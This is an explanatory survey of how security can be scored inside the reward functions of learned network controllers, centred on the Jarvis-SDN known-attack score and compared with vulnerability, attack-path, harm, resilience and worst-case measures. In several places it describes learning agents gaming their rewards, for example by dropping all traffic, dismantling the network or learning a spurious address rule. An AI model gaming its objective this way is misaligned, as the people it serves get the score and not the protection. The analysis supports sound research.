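# Scoring the security of learned network controllers by their resistance to known attacks

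## What a learned network controller does and why it needs a number for security

A learned network controller is a program that learns, from data or by trial and error, how to handle a computer network's traffic or respond to intrusions. Engineers usually train it by reinforcement learning. After each action, a formula called the reward function gives the program a number, and training adjusts the program to increase the long-run total of these numbers. Security has no obvious measure, unlike throughput and delay, but it can directly influence what the controller learns only if the reward includes a number for it.

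*A Security-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Framework for Software Defined Networks* (Mudgerikar, Bertino and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to put a number on a controller's security. Its system, Jarvis-SDN, extracts patterns of malicious traffic from recordings of past attacks and builds them into the controller's objective, so security means the ability to protect against attacks already on record. The result is a known-attack score, which measures how well a controller protects against a fixed collection of recorded or scripted attacks, called the attack catalogue. How useful this score is depends first on what the controller can read from the network and what it can do there.

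### What the controller reads and what it can do

In many older networks, each router or switch runs its own decision-making software. Software-defined networking (SDN) moves the decisions into a separate program. *Software-Defined Networking (SDN)* (Haleplidis, Pentikousis and colleagues, 2015) calls the part that makes decisions the control plane. The devices that forward, drop or change packets on its instructions make up the forwarding plane. The SDN controller is in the control plane, and because it is ordinary software, a learned program can take over some or all of its decisions.

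OpenFlow is a protocol that a controller uses to manage switches. Under the Open Networking Foundation's *OpenFlow Switch Specification Version 1.3.5* (2015), each switch holds tables of flow entries. Each entry has match fields that select packets by their header values, along with counters and instructions for the packets that match. The controller can add, change and delete entries while the network runs.

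*Improving Network Flow Definition and Applicability* (2018) quotes an Internet standard that defines a flow as a set of packets that pass an observation point during some time interval and share certain properties. Here, the shared properties are the endpoints, so one user's traffic to one web server is a flow.

The controller gets little information about each flow. Ryu, a widely used controller program, returns a packet count, a byte count and a duration for each flow entry, according to its *ofctl rest* documentation. Jarvis-SDN uses four numbers per flow, refreshed every second: packets and bytes from the user to the server, and packets and bytes back. *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense* (Jamshidi, Shahabi and colleagues, 2026) gives its controllers nine readings per switch, including traffic rate, queue length and how widely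 the traffic's sources are spread.

Neither system reads the contents of packets, which Mudgerikar and colleagues consider impractical at the speed and size of current networks. So when someone tries to guess a password over the network, the controller can detect it only from the volume and timing of the packets. OpenFlow's packet counters include packets that the switch drops, so where a switch keeps those counters, the controller can still measure a flow after blocking it.

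Jamshidi and colleagues use six actions, which cover most of what an SDN defence can do to a flow. The table's last column gives the value they assigned to each action's dependence on the controller.

| Action | Effect on the flow | Dependence on the controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Allow | It passes untouched | 0.00 |
| Alert | It passes, and the system records it as suspicious | 0.05 |
| Mirror | It passes, and a monitor receives a copy | 0.15 |
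| Rate-limit | The switch caps its speed | 0.35 |
| Drop | The switch discards its packets | 0.65 |
| Quarantine | The switch diverts it to a restricted path | 0.90 |

The column matters because the stronger actions require the controller to install new rules in the switches. When many such requests are waiting, a rule takes effect late and the network slows for everyone in the meantime, even if the defensive action was correct.

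Jarvis-SDN has fewer actions to choose from. For each flow, it chooses what share of the packets to drop, from none to all in steps of ten percentage points. Controllers built for traffic management can also reroute traffic. The controller described in *EnvelopeTC* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts rate limits, moves traffic between priority queues, and sends flows larger than 10 megabytes along a different path.

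### How reinforcement learning trains it

Reinforcement learning has a small vocabulary. The state is the set of numbers that describe the network at a given moment, such as the flow counters. An action is one of the choices above. The reward is the number that follows the action, and the policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, give the standard definition of what training tries to maximise, the discounted return:

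G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose a controller acts once a second for three seconds and earns one point for each megabyte that reaches a server. If it lets everything through in the first second, 10 megabytes arrive, a queue builds up, and only 2 megabytes arrive in each of the next two seconds. If it limits the rate from the start, 6 megabytes arrive every second. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the first policy has a return of 10 + 1.8 + 1.62, about 13.4, and the second has a return of 6 + 5.4 + 4.86, about 16.3, so training will favor the second policy. With γ = 0.5, the returns are 11.5 and 10.5, so training will favor the first. The rewards and the discount factor determine this preference without anyone having to write a rule about queues.

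A real controller cannot try every sequence of actions, so it has to estimate. Jarvis-SDN uses deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates a quantity Q(s, a): the total reward still to come if the controller takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. After each step, training nudges the estimate towards the reward that actually came plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state:

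Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets how much each update changes the controller's estimates. Early in training, the controller picks many actions at random to find out what rewards they bring. Later, it relies more and more on its estimates.

### When throughput is all that counts

If the 10 megabytes a second in the example came from a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to make a server unusable for everyone else, the controller would earn the same points. A megabyte of attack traffic earns as much as a megabyte of someone's video call, and an attacker can usually send more. Mudgerikar and colleagues motivate Jarvis-SDN by arguing that a controller that has learned to maximise throughput can end up helping a high-volume denial-of-service attack spread. They infer this from the form of the reward and don't report it happening on a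 live network, but the reasoning applies to any reward that counts bytes regardless of their purpose.

Recent designs rarely reward throughput alone. Jia and colleagues give their controller a score that rises with throughput and falls with delay, packet loss, broken service agreements and abrupt changes of action. (Their learner is a decision tree that compares the scores of two candidate actions, so the issue is not limited to reinforcement learning.) In a case study in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a controller divides a company's traffic between several links, and a "safety" filter, which protects quality of service, blocks any division likely to break limits on delay or jitter (the variation in delay).

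Such terms help against floods, because a flood causes congestion, which lowers the controller's score. But they help only to the extent that an attack damages performance. Password guessing produces modest traffic and delays nobody, so a controller can let it through indefinitely without lowering its score under either of these objectives.

### Why throughput is easy to score and security is not

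Measuring throughput means reading a byte counter twice, a second apart, and subtracting the first reading from the second. The result is available almost at once, so training can link it to the action that caused it.

The nearest equivalent for security would be a count of incidents, but a count of zero could mean that the controller kept attackers out, that nobody attacked that week, or that an attacker got in and the sensors missed it. In *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024) estimated that the defender of a simulated company network could realistically notice 50% of the cases in which an attacker adds a user account, 15% of those in which the attacker adds a process, and 5% of those in which the attacker opens a new session. These figures are not field measurements. At 5% per session, and if each detection is independent of the others, an attacker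 who opens ten sessions has about a 60% chance of setting off no alert. A controller rewarded for having no observed incidents would then receive its full reward for that week.

Harm also tends to be rare and late, which makes it hard for reinforcement learning to learn from. If an attack turns up once in many thousands of flows, the controller seldom receives the penalty it is supposed to learn from. Many break-ins do their damage weeks after the first suspicious packet, and discounting reduces the weight of later losses. Mudgerikar and colleagues trained with steps of one second, episodes of one minute and a discount factor of 0.95. At the first second of an episode, a loss in the last second carries about 5% of its full weight, and a loss an hour later carries none because it falls outside the episode.

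Security also involves an opponent, unlike congestion, which depends on demand and link capacity. An attacker can find out what the defence blocks and do something else, so a score that was accurate last month may be wrong now because attackers have adapted to the defence it measured. Oesch and colleagues describe adversaries as constantly trying to rewrite the rules of the game. Hicks and colleagues, whose paper draws on a workshop of 25 specialists in November 2025, list the difficulty of expressing security goals as a single number among the reasons cyber defence is hard for reinforcement learning.

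The reward still requires a single number for security, since the controller has to trade security against throughput in one sum. Candidates range from counts of a system's vulnerabilities to the severity of the threats it faces. Jarvis-SDN takes its number from intrusion detection, an older field.

### Intrusion detection and its two error rates

An intrusion detection system monitors a network or a single computer for malicious activity and raises an alert when it finds any. Signature-based systems compare what they observe with recorded patterns of known attacks. They work well on those attacks but tend to miss others. Anomaly-based systems model normal activity and flag whatever departs from it. They can catch new attacks, but they will also flag harmless changes such as a new backup program or an unusually busy afternoon.

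Mudgerikar and colleagues had used the anomaly approach in earlier work on smart homes, where devices have a limited number of states and residents behave fairly regularly. They argue that it does not carry over to networks because there are too many applications for anyone to build an accurate picture of benign traffic, which leads to false alarms. For Jarvis-SDN they therefore chose signatures. Their signature is a learned scorer that rates a flow from its packet and byte counts, whereas a traditional signature may be a particular sequence of bytes inside a packet. "Known attack" here thus means traffic whose counts resemble those of a recorded attack.

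Two rates describe how well such a detector works. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of malicious cases it flags. The false positive rate is the share of benign cases it flags. Both are needed to judge a detector, because one that flags everything has a detection rate of 100% but also a false positive rate of 100%.

The detection rate and false positive rate together do not determine how often an alarm is right, because that also depends on how common attacks are. If 100 of 10,000 flows are malicious, a detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 2% flags 95 of the malicious flows and 198 of the 9,900 benign ones, so about two in three alarms are false. In a conventional intrusion detection system, those 198 false alarms take up an analyst's time. When the detector's output steers a controller, they can slow or break the connections of 198 legitimate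 users.

### Traffic controllers and defence agents

Jarvis-SDN is a traffic controller with a security term, one of two families of controller for which people need a security number. Its main job is to set rates for everyone's traffic, most of which is harmless. The known-attack score is one weighted part of its reward, alongside the performance measures.

The other family consists of agents trained only to defend a network. They train in a cyber gym, a simulated network in which a blue agent, the defender, plays against a red agent, the attacker. Some gyms add green agents, which imitate ordinary users. A typical gym is CybORG, which researchers have used for a series of public challenges. In the version that Oesch and colleagues examined, red and blue take turns. For each computer on the network, the blue agent sees whether the red agent has just scanned or exploited it and how far the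 red agent has compromised it. By default the blue agent observes every red action, so Oesch and colleagues added detection probabilities.

The agent has to train in a simulator because it learns from its mistakes over thousands or even millions of rounds, and no operator would allow that on a working network.

Hicks and colleagues give an example of the rewards in use: −2 when the attacker compromises a computer, −1 when the defender restores one, and +0.1 for a step without intervention. Choosing these values involves a judgement about security. Unless the designer sets separate values for different computers, one compromise cancels the reward from twenty quiet steps, whether it affects a receptionist's laptop or the payroll server. This kind of reward also does not measure disruption to normal traffic. Hicks and colleagues warn that without green agents, the blue agent may learn to defend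 the network in ways that severely disrupt that traffic.

In a cyber gym, the simulator holds the complete state of the network, so the designer can base the reward on which computers are actually compromised, whether or not the blue agent noticed. A traffic controller on a live network has no such record and must infer malicious activity from counters. But the gym's reward can reflect only the attacks that somebody programmed into the red agent, so the red agent's repertoire is also an attack catalogue.

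The families overlap. The agents of Jamshidi and colleagues are designed for defense, but they act on flows through SDN switches, and their reward combines the correctness of each defensive action with delay, controller load and operating cost.

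## Choosing what the security number should measure

A designer can measure security at several points between an attacker's first attempt and the damage it does. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu, 2016) sorts existing measures into four families: a system's vulnerabilities, its defences, the threats against it, and the situations that result when the threats meet the vulnerabilities and defences. For a server whose users have weak passwords, the passwords are a vulnerability, someone guessing them is a threat, a limit on repeated connections is a defence, and the situation is whether the guesser gets in.

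The known-attack score measures how well a defence resists a fixed list of threats. Mudgerikar and colleagues note that their framework can use other security metrics, so whoever builds the controller can choose which to use.

### What a measure has to do inside a reward

A security measure used in a reward has to work differently from a security audit, which can take a week and end in a grade. Training uses the measure after every action and pushes the controller towards whatever raises it, which leads to four requirements.

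- **It must be computable at every step.** A calculation that takes one minute, repeated over a million training steps, takes almost two years.
- **It must respond to the controller's actions.** If the measure has the same value whatever the controller does, it adds the same amount to every policy's return, and training learns nothing from it.
- **It must be comparable across policies.** If one controller ran during a quiet month and another during a busy one, their incident counts say little about which is better.
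- **It must be hard to raise without raising security.** On any measure that counts only the attacks stopped, a controller that drops all traffic gets full marks.

Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense*, give a similar list for measures of resilience, the ability to recover from an attack with little effect on operations. They also ask for repeatable comparison between defences, and add that a measure should combine results over many attacks and networks, track an attack as it develops, and let defenders set their own priorities. They don't ask for resistance to gaming, which matters most when a learning program is maximising the measure.

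### The argument for scoring known attacks

Mudgerikar and colleagues give few reasons for measuring protection against known attacks, but a fuller case would have four premises:

1. Labelled recordings of attacks exist.
2. Anyone who replays the same recordings against the same controller should get the same result.
3. Failing to stop an attack already on record is inexcusable.
4. Many real attacks reuse known methods.

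If all four conditions hold, a controller with a high score will stop a good part of the attacks it faces in use, and other people can check the score.

The easiest premise to accept is that recordings of attacks exist. Jarvis-SDN uses CICIDS, a dataset with five days of full packet captures that include password guessing, denial of service and attacks on web applications. Whoever stages an attack for a recording knows which flows belong to it, so the data comes with labels. Operators rarely have such labels for live traffic.

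Replaying recorded attacks makes scores comparable because every controller faces identical attacks, but a recording cannot react to what the controller does. If a controller drops half of an attacker's packets, a live attacker might slow down, retry or give up, while the recorded attack continues unchanged. Mudgerikar and colleagues handwrote a rule for how dropped packets change the traffic, so others can reproduce their results only by using the same rule.

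The claim that failure on a known attack is inexcusable is a value judgement, and *Guarantees in Security* (2024) offers a way to defend it. It argues that no defence is ever final, and that defenders should look for evidence that a system is insecure, patch both the system and its defence in response, and repeat. On this view, an attack catalogue is the list of failures found so far, and the known-attack score checks whether any of them recurs. Software engineers likewise rerun regression tests after each change to make sure that old bugs have not returned.

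However, this defence supports a stricter requirement than the one in Jarvis-SDN. If failing on a known attack is inexcusable, stopping every attack in the catalogue should be a minimum standard, whatever that does to throughput. Jarvis-SDN instead makes security one term in a weighted sum, which allows the controller to let a known attack through whenever the gain in performance is large enough.

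The case for using the score as a forecast depends on the empirical premise that most attackers reuse known methods. If that is true, a high score is some evidence of how well the controller will resist next month's attacks. Otherwise, the score is still useful as a regression test, but training a controller to maximise it prepares the controller mainly for past attacks. Figures on how many real attacks are new belong with the estimate of what a catalogue leaves out.

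Anomaly detection would not need a catalogue of known attacks. Mudgerikar and colleagues decided against it and leave it to future work, but they concede that it could be better at identifying unknown attacks. An anomaly score used as a reward, though, would reward the controller for suppressing unusual traffic. *Safeguard* (2026), a paper on security controls for software-defined networks, points out that network traffic evolves. Some traffic that looks unusual now will therefore become normal.

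### Counting weaknesses and the paths between them

The simplest alternative is to add up the severities of a network's known vulnerabilities:

V = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

Security teams commonly rate the severity of flaws from 0 to 10. A network with one flaw rated 9 and two rated 4 has a total of 17, and patching the worst flaw lowers it to 8. Scanning software supplies the ratings, so the total is easy to compute. But a traffic controller cannot patch flaws, so the total stays at 17 whether the controller drops every packet of an attack or none. A defence agent with more powers could lower the total, but the quickest way would be to switch servers off.

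A total also leaves out how flaws combine. *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks* (Farooq and Zhu, 2026) treats risk as emerging from interactions between tightly coupled parts of a network rather than from isolated vulnerabilities. For example, an attacker who takes over the SDN controller can change the forwarding rules and so reroute, intercept or drop traffic anywhere in the network. A flaw rated 4 that helps an attacker reach that controller may therefore matter more than a flaw rated 9 on a printer that connects to nothing important.

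Attack-path measures take these connections into account. Podder, Caglar and colleagues (2025), in *SPEAR*, describe each possible attack by the conditions it needs and the changes it makes. Planning software then looks for a chain of attacks that leads from the attacker's starting point to a target. From these chains they define two measures. Impenetrability is 1 if no chain reaches the target and 0 if any does. Attack difficulty is the number of attacks in the shortest chain:

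D = min |E|, over all chains E that reach the target

If there is no chain, D takes a value larger than the length of any possible chain.

Suppose an attacker can reach a database in two steps through the web server, or in three steps through the mail server and an administrator's machine. D is the length of the shorter path, 2, and patching the web server raises it to 3. Unplugging the database would raise D further, so a learning program scored on D alone could improve its score by dismantling the network. Podder and colleagues therefore pair both measures with a second function that is 1 only if legitimate traffic still has a path to every service it needs.

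Speed is a bigger obstacle to using D in a reward. Earlier models usually assumed that an attacker never loses privileges, which keeps the search manageable. Podder and colleagues drop that assumption because it rules out some realistic behaviour, such as returning to a machine already visited. In their more general model, deciding whether any attack path exists is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Modern planners can still handle many large networks, but a search fast enough for an administrator comparing a few designs may be far too slow to run after every action in training.

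D is also a coarse signal. If ten different chains have two steps each, closing nine of them leaves D at 2, so the controller gets no credit for the work. Three trivial attacks count as harder than two very difficult ones. And because the model takes its vulnerabilities from a scanner, a flaw that nobody has discovered is missing from it. (A related measure, k-zero-day safety, counts how many undiscovered flaws an attacker would need.)

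### Measuring harm directly

Most operators care more about what happens to their machines and users than about weaknesses. The defender's aim in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018) is likewise to preserve the critical servers and as many other nodes as possible. The paper's example network has 32 nodes and 48 links, and the defender can, for instance, reconnect a node or move the critical server.

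A bare version of such a measure is

H = (healthy nodes in service) − (compromised nodes)

If the attacker would otherwise take 12 of the 32 nodes, doing nothing gives H = 20 − 12 = 8. Isolating five healthy nodes early, so that the attacker gets only two, gives H = 25 − 2 = 23. But if the attack would have stopped at three nodes on its own, doing nothing gives H = 29 − 3 = 26, and isolating the five nodes would be a mistake. H falls when the defender isolates healthy nodes as well as when the attacker compromises them, whereas a count of blocked attacks leaves out the disruption that isolation causes.

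It is difficult to find out which nodes are compromised, and *ATMoS*, by Akbari, Tahoun and colleagues, notes that the 2018 paper doesn't explain how a deployed system would do it. *ATMoS* avoids the problem during training by using simulated hosts. Some imitate ordinary users and report measures such as page load time, while others carry out attacks and report how often they succeed. The defender moves hosts between a virtual network with light security checks and one with heavy checks. Its reward is designed to rise with the quality of service for the benign hosts and fall with the success of the attacks.

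To speed up training, Akbari and colleagues' experiments replaced that harm-based measure with a reward based on how many hosts the defender had placed in the correct virtual network. With three hosts, the reward ran from −3 to 0. The defender therefore gets full credit for placing a malicious host in the heavily protected network, even if the protection fails to stop the host's attack.

Cheung, Claypoole and colleagues, in *EIReLaND*, made much the same substitution. They describe the reward in general as preserving the health of the network. In their main example the attack is a SYN flood, in which an attacker opens huge numbers of connections from forged addresses and never completes them, so that the server runs out of room for anyone else. The reward there was

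R = (correct decisions to allow or block) − (incorrect decisions)

Over 100 addresses, 90 correct decisions and 10 incorrect ones give a score of 80. Both systems therefore trained on agreement with labels, for attacks that the experimenters had chosen. In practice this is a known-attack score, so the evidence that these defenders learn successfully shows that they can raise this kind of score, not that they reduce harm.

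EIReLaND also shows two ways in which the score can go wrong. The first is that blocking a connection hides whether the block was right. The system can tell whether an allowed connection was benign by checking whether its opening exchange was completed, but a blocked connection never gets that far. Cheung and colleagues got around this by letting all traffic through during learning, whatever the controller recommended. That works in a test network, but on a live one it would let the flood in.

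The score can also rise for the wrong reason. In the easiest test, every benign address began with 10 and every malicious address began with a number from 100 to 255. When Cheung and colleagues approximated the learned policy with a decision tree, they got a single rule, which allows a connection if the first number of its address is 55 or less and blocks it otherwise. The policy got a perfect score without learning anything about floods. SYN flood attackers forge their addresses, so one who picked addresses beginning with 20 would get past that rule every time.

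The volume of malicious traffic can also be a poor measure of damage, since a stolen password file may be only a few kilobytes long. Akbari and colleagues criticise an earlier defender against denial of service whose reward depended partly on malicious throughput. They argue that for most kinds of attack, the damage is not proportional to the amount of malicious traffic that reaches the victim. The same objection applies to Jarvis-SDN, because the penalty that trains its scorer grows with the number of malicious bytes let through.

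### Recovery over time

A harm count for a whole episode doesn't show when the harm happened. Suppose two defenders each suffer five disruptions in 100 steps. The first suffers all five in the first ten steps, and then the attack is over, while the second suffers one every twenty steps with no sign of stopping. Most operators would prefer the first defender, even though the totals are equal.

Cadet and colleagues capture this by measuring the drop in resilience over short intervals:

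ΔR = Σᵢ wᵢ Σⱼ Nⱼ × cost(i, j)

Here Nⱼ is the number of times the attacker disrupts service j during the interval, cost(i, j) is the harm each disruption does to goal i, and wᵢ is the importance of that goal. The goals are confidentiality (keeping data secret), availability (keeping services running) and integrity (keeping data correct).

Their case study is a payroll system with an authentication server, a database and a web server. Leaving integrity aside, suppose the attacker disrupts the database four times and the web server once in ten steps. Each disruption of the database lowers confidentiality by 10 and availability by 2, and each disruption of the web server lowers only availability, by 10. With weights of 0.7 for confidentiality and 0.3 for availability, the total drop is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 18 = 33.4. If the operator swaps the weights, the same attack gives a drop of 24.6.

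To compare networks, Cadet and colleagues divide the drop by a maximum, which they compute by taking, separately for each goal, the server whose disruption does the most harm. In this example the maximum is 100 and the normalised drop is about 0.33. But the attacker can disrupt only one service per step, and with the first set of weights the worst possible attack, on the database at every step, gives a drop of 76. A complete failure of the defence would therefore score 0.76 here but 1 on a network where the same server is the most harmful to disrupt for every goal, so the normalised drops of different networks are only roughly comparable.

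Resilience is more useful for judging a controller than for training one. A single step has at most one disruption, so the formula reduces to a weighted count of harm, and the pattern of recovery appears only over longer intervals. Cadet and colleagues found that a tenth of the episode is a good starting length. Their measure also assumes that someone can observe every disruption, which is easy in CybORG but hard elsewhere. They define it for one attacking strategy at a time and then combine the results over several, so the score again depends on which strategies are in the catalogue.

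### The worst an undetected attacker could do

Control theory offers a measure that needs no list of past attacks. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, review methods for systems such as power grids and water networks, where a controller acts on a physical process through a communication network. Impact metrics measure the damage an attack can cause. In simplified form, the worst case is

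impact = max (loss of performance), over all attacks with f(r) ≤ τ

The quantity r is the gap between what the sensors report and what the operator's model predicts, f converts that gap into an alarm level, and τ is the threshold for an alarm. The maximum therefore covers every attack that does not trigger an alarm. Anand and colleagues use seven connected water tanks as an example. The operator measures the level in one tank, but the level that matters is in another, and the attacker interferes with the commands that control the supply.

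A rough equivalent for a computer network is an alarm that goes off when one source makes more than 100 login attempts a minute. The worst undetected attacker makes exactly 100 a minute, or 144,000 a day. Lowering the threshold to 10 cuts this to 14,400 a day but causes more false alarms. This calculation doesn't require a recording of a password-guessing attack.

The review also covers resource metrics, which give the minimum number of components an attacker has to control. Needing fewer components suggests that an attack is more likely, much as a shorter attack path does in SPEAR.

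These measures require a model rather than recordings. The standard analysis assumes that the process and controller are linear and that the attacker knows the process, the controller, the detector, and the detector's threshold. It usually also assumes that the attacker can tamper with sensors or actuators but not both, because a fully informed attacker who controls both can stay undetectable. A neural network controller is not linear, and network traffic has no equations as simple as those for water tanks. Designers can still search for damaging attacks on such a controller, but the worst attack they find only shows that the true worst case is at least that bad.

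### Whether security can be quantified at all

Some researchers doubt that any of these numbers measures security. *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveyed work from 1981 to 2008 and classified it by what researchers tried to quantify, what they assumed and how they checked their results. The survey found the validity of most methods "strikingly unclear" and could not determine what valid results existed about the security of systems in operation. NIST (2009), the American standards institute, gave a milder assessment, that decades of attempts to measure computer security had met with varying degrees of success.

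Engineers can usefully estimate how reliable a system is against accidental failure. Sanders (2014), in *Quantitative Security Metrics*, agrees that an intelligent, determined and well-funded adversary is a far greater challenge, but he argues that an imperfect prediction is better than none, provided people respect its limits. In 2016, Pendleton and colleagues still described the problem as one that "stubbornly remains open".

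A deeper objection is that although a successful attack proves a system was insecure, no observation proves that a system is secure, since an attack nobody has tried may still work. *The Unfalsifiability of Security Claims* (Herley, 2016) gives an example of advice that can persist as a result. Someone with 100 accounts who followed the usual rules about strong passwords and never reused one would have to memorise about 4,500 random bits, the equivalent of 1,361 digits of pi.

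The two sides agree more than they seem to. A comment on the Shostack + Friends Blog stresses that the 2009 survey calls quantification unachieved so far, not hopeless, and quotes its author as "clearly not attempting to reject modeling or quantification as a fundamentally good idea". *Guarantees in Security* goes further by giving up the search for a final guarantee and treating each new failure as a reason to improve the defence. The two sides still disagree about how far to trust a number before anyone has checked it against real attacks.

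For a learned controller, the answer depends on which claim the number supports. Anyone with the recording can test the claim that the controller blocked 95% of the malicious flows in it, but the objections apply in full to the claim that the controller is 95% secure, which the recording is not enough to test.

In the slides for his talk *Making Sound Design Decisions Using Quantitative Security Metrics* (2014), Sanders observes that some systems are more secure than others, then asks which ones and by how much. A reward that is a weighted sum of security and performance depends on both answers. Suppose policy A scores 0.9 for security and 0.5 for performance, and policy B scores 0.7 and 0.8. With equal weights, B scores higher overall, 0.75 to 0.70. If a different but equally defensible scale gives B a security score of 0.5, A scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65. Both scales rank A as more secure,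 but they produce different controllers. None of the measures above determines which scale to use.

### Matching the measure to the controller

A traffic controller on a live network can compute very little each second. Flow counters are enough to calculate a known-attack score and to estimate how much apparently legitimate traffic gets through, but they don't show which machines an attacker controls. This is the strongest practical reason for Mudgerikar and colleagues' choice. For a defence agent in a cyber gym, a harm-based reward is available and usually better, with resilience as a check on the trained agent. Vulnerability totals and attack paths are more useful to network designers than to a program that sets traffic rates.

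| Measure | What it needs | What it rewards | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known-attack score | Labelled recordings or scripted attacks | Stopping traffic that resembles attacks in the catalogue | Attacks unlike those in the catalogue, and damage unrelated to traffic patterns |
| Vulnerability total | A scan and severity ratings | Removing known flaws | How flaws combine, and anything a controller does without patching |
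| Attack difficulty | A model of machines, connections and known flaws | Lengthening the shortest attack path | Undiscovered flaws, how hard each step is, and progress on other paths |
| Harm to hosts and users | The true state of each machine, and service measurements | Fewer compromised machines and more service | Compromises that nobody detects, and attacks absent from training |
| Resilience over time | A record of each disruption, with costs and priorities | Fewer costly disruptions and faster recovery | Harm outside the listed services, and attacking strategies not tested |
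| Worst-case impact | A mathematical model of the system and its detector | Limiting what an undetected attacker can do | Behaviour outside the model, and how likely the worst case is |

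## Building the score from recorded attacks

A controller that acts every second needs a known-attack score every second, which a recording of past traffic doesn't provide by itself. Mudgerikar and colleagues therefore trained a separate program, the scorer, on recorded traffic and used its output as the security term in the controller's reward. The scorer learns a partial attack signature, which it uses to rate a flow as malicious or benign from short intervals, before the flow has ended.

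### Why signatures of whole flows come too late

Intrusion datasets usually describe each flow in one row of figures, such as its duration, total number of packets and average packet size. A program called CICFlowMeter produced the rows in CICIDS, the dataset behind Jarvis-SDN. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, in *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (2021), read the program's source code and found that it completes a row when one side signals the end of the connection, or after 120 seconds. A detector that needs the finished row therefore cannot identify a two-minute flood of 10 megabytes a second until the flood is over and 1.2 gigabytes have reached the server.

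Running the same detector early doesn't help much. Suppose password guessers send more than 500 packets over a complete flow, and people logging in normally send fewer than 50. After one second, a guesser has sent only 20, so a rule learned from complete flows classifies the guesser as an ordinary user.

Mudgerikar and colleagues instead cut the recordings into one-minute episodes of 60 one-second intervals and trained the scorer on the intervals. After each interval, the scorer reads the four packet and byte counts and chooses one of the eleven drop levels. This gives it less evidence for each choice. In the first second, for example, someone guessing passwords and someone who has mistyped one can produce nearly the same counts.

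### From a recording to a reward

The training data contained 20,177 malicious episodes and 126,714 benign ones, so about one episode in seven was malicious. The malicious episodes cover ten kinds of attack: password guessing against two services (file transfer and remote login), four denial-of-service tools, one distributed denial-of-service attack, and three attacks on web applications. CICIDS, which itself covers only a selection of attacks, also contains port scans, botnet traffic, an infiltration and the Heartbleed attack, but Mudgerikar and colleagues did not include these.

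During replay, the scorer receives a reward after each interval:

R = (1 − a) × b × β, in a benign episode

R = −(1 − a) × b × µ, in a malicious episode

Here a is the share of packets it drops and b is the number of bytes the user sent to the server in that interval. The designer chooses β and µ, both between 0 and 1. β sets the credit for benign bytes let through, and µ sets the penalty for malicious bytes let through. (The paper's text links µ to false positives and β to false negatives, which is the reverse of what its formula does.)

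Suppose a user sends 20,000 bytes in one second and the scorer drops 30% of the packets, so about 14,000 bytes get through. With β = 0.5 and µ = 0.8, the reward is 7,000 if the episode is benign and −11,200 if it is malicious. If the scorer drops every packet, the reward is zero in both cases.

The scorer doesn't know which kind of episode it is in. If the probability that the flow is malicious is p, the expected reward for the interval is

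(1 − a) × b × [(1 − p)β − pµ]

The bracket is positive when p is below β/(β + µ), which is about 0.38 with these weights. For that second alone, the best choice is to let everything through below this threshold and block everything above it. With β = 0.25 and µ = 1, the threshold falls to 0.2, and the scorer blocks many more flows that are probably benign. Intermediate drop levels help only if they change what happens in later seconds. The ratio of β to µ therefore determines how much disruption to legitimate users is acceptable, before anyone has chosen how to weigh security against performance.

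The formula also limits what counts as harm. The scorer reads the bytes the server sends back, but the reward ignores them, so a stolen file adds no penalty beyond that for the request that fetched it. Because the penalty grows with volume, an attack that keeps a server busy with 200 bytes a second receives 1/5,000 of the penalty for a flood of a megabyte a second, although both can make the server unusable. The catalogue includes two such slow attacks, Slowloris and Slowhttptest. The label covers the whole episode, so the full penalty applies to every byte in a malicious minute, including seconds in which the attacker does nothing harmful.

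The scorer is a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, which gives it roughly 5,200 parameters if it has one output per drop level. The share of random choices starts at 100% and is multiplied by 0.995 at each reduction, so it halves about every 138 reductions.

### Why a label is not enough

An ordinary classifier could also use the four counts to label the flow malicious or benign. But adding that label to the reward would not help train the controller, because the label is the same whether the controller drops all of the flow's packets or none.

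Deep Q-learning avoids this because its value Q(s, a) depends on the action as well as the state. Take a flow that is certainly malicious, sends 20,000 bytes a second and will be blocked from the next second on. With µ = 0.8, letting all of it through now has a value of −16,000, dropping half has a value of −8,000, and dropping everything has a value of 0. The controller's security score D is the average of these values over all n users' flows:

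D = (1/n) × [Q(s₁, a₁) + … + Q(sₙ, aₙ)]

The simplest alternative would be to multiply the classifier's label by the share of traffic let through, which also gives a number that depends on the action. Mudgerikar and colleagues compared Q only with the classifier's unadjusted confidence that a flow was malicious. In their rate-control experiment, a controller rewarded using that confidence ended up treating malicious and benign flows alike. This is good evidence that the label alone fails, but it doesn't show that fixing the problem requires deep Q-learning.

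Q adds an estimate of later consequences to the simple multiplication, but the estimate assumes that the scorer's own policy will make every later decision. In Jarvis-SDN the controller makes those decisions, and it also takes throughput into account. If the scorer would block a flow in the next second but the controller will keep letting it through, Q understates the harm. Q is also already a total over future seconds, so a controller that adds it up second by second can count the same later bytes several times.

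### Accuracy on known attacks

Mudgerikar and colleagues compared four scorers on attacks similar to those in training, then repeated the test with random noise added to the data to imitate packet loss, irregular timing and deliberate disguise. A decision tree classifies a flow with a series of yes-or-no tests on its counts, a random forest combines the votes of many such trees, and the deep network is an ordinary neural classifier. The fourth scorer, a deep Q-network (DQN), is the one trained with the reward above. The figures are percentages of intervals classified correctly.

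| Scorer | No added noise | Low noise | High noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 99.92 | 70.58 | 26.60 |
| Random forest | 99.93 | 80.14 | 24.83 |
| Deep network | 97.22 | 95.56 | 80.24 |
| DQN | 88.27 | 79.53 | 71.21 |

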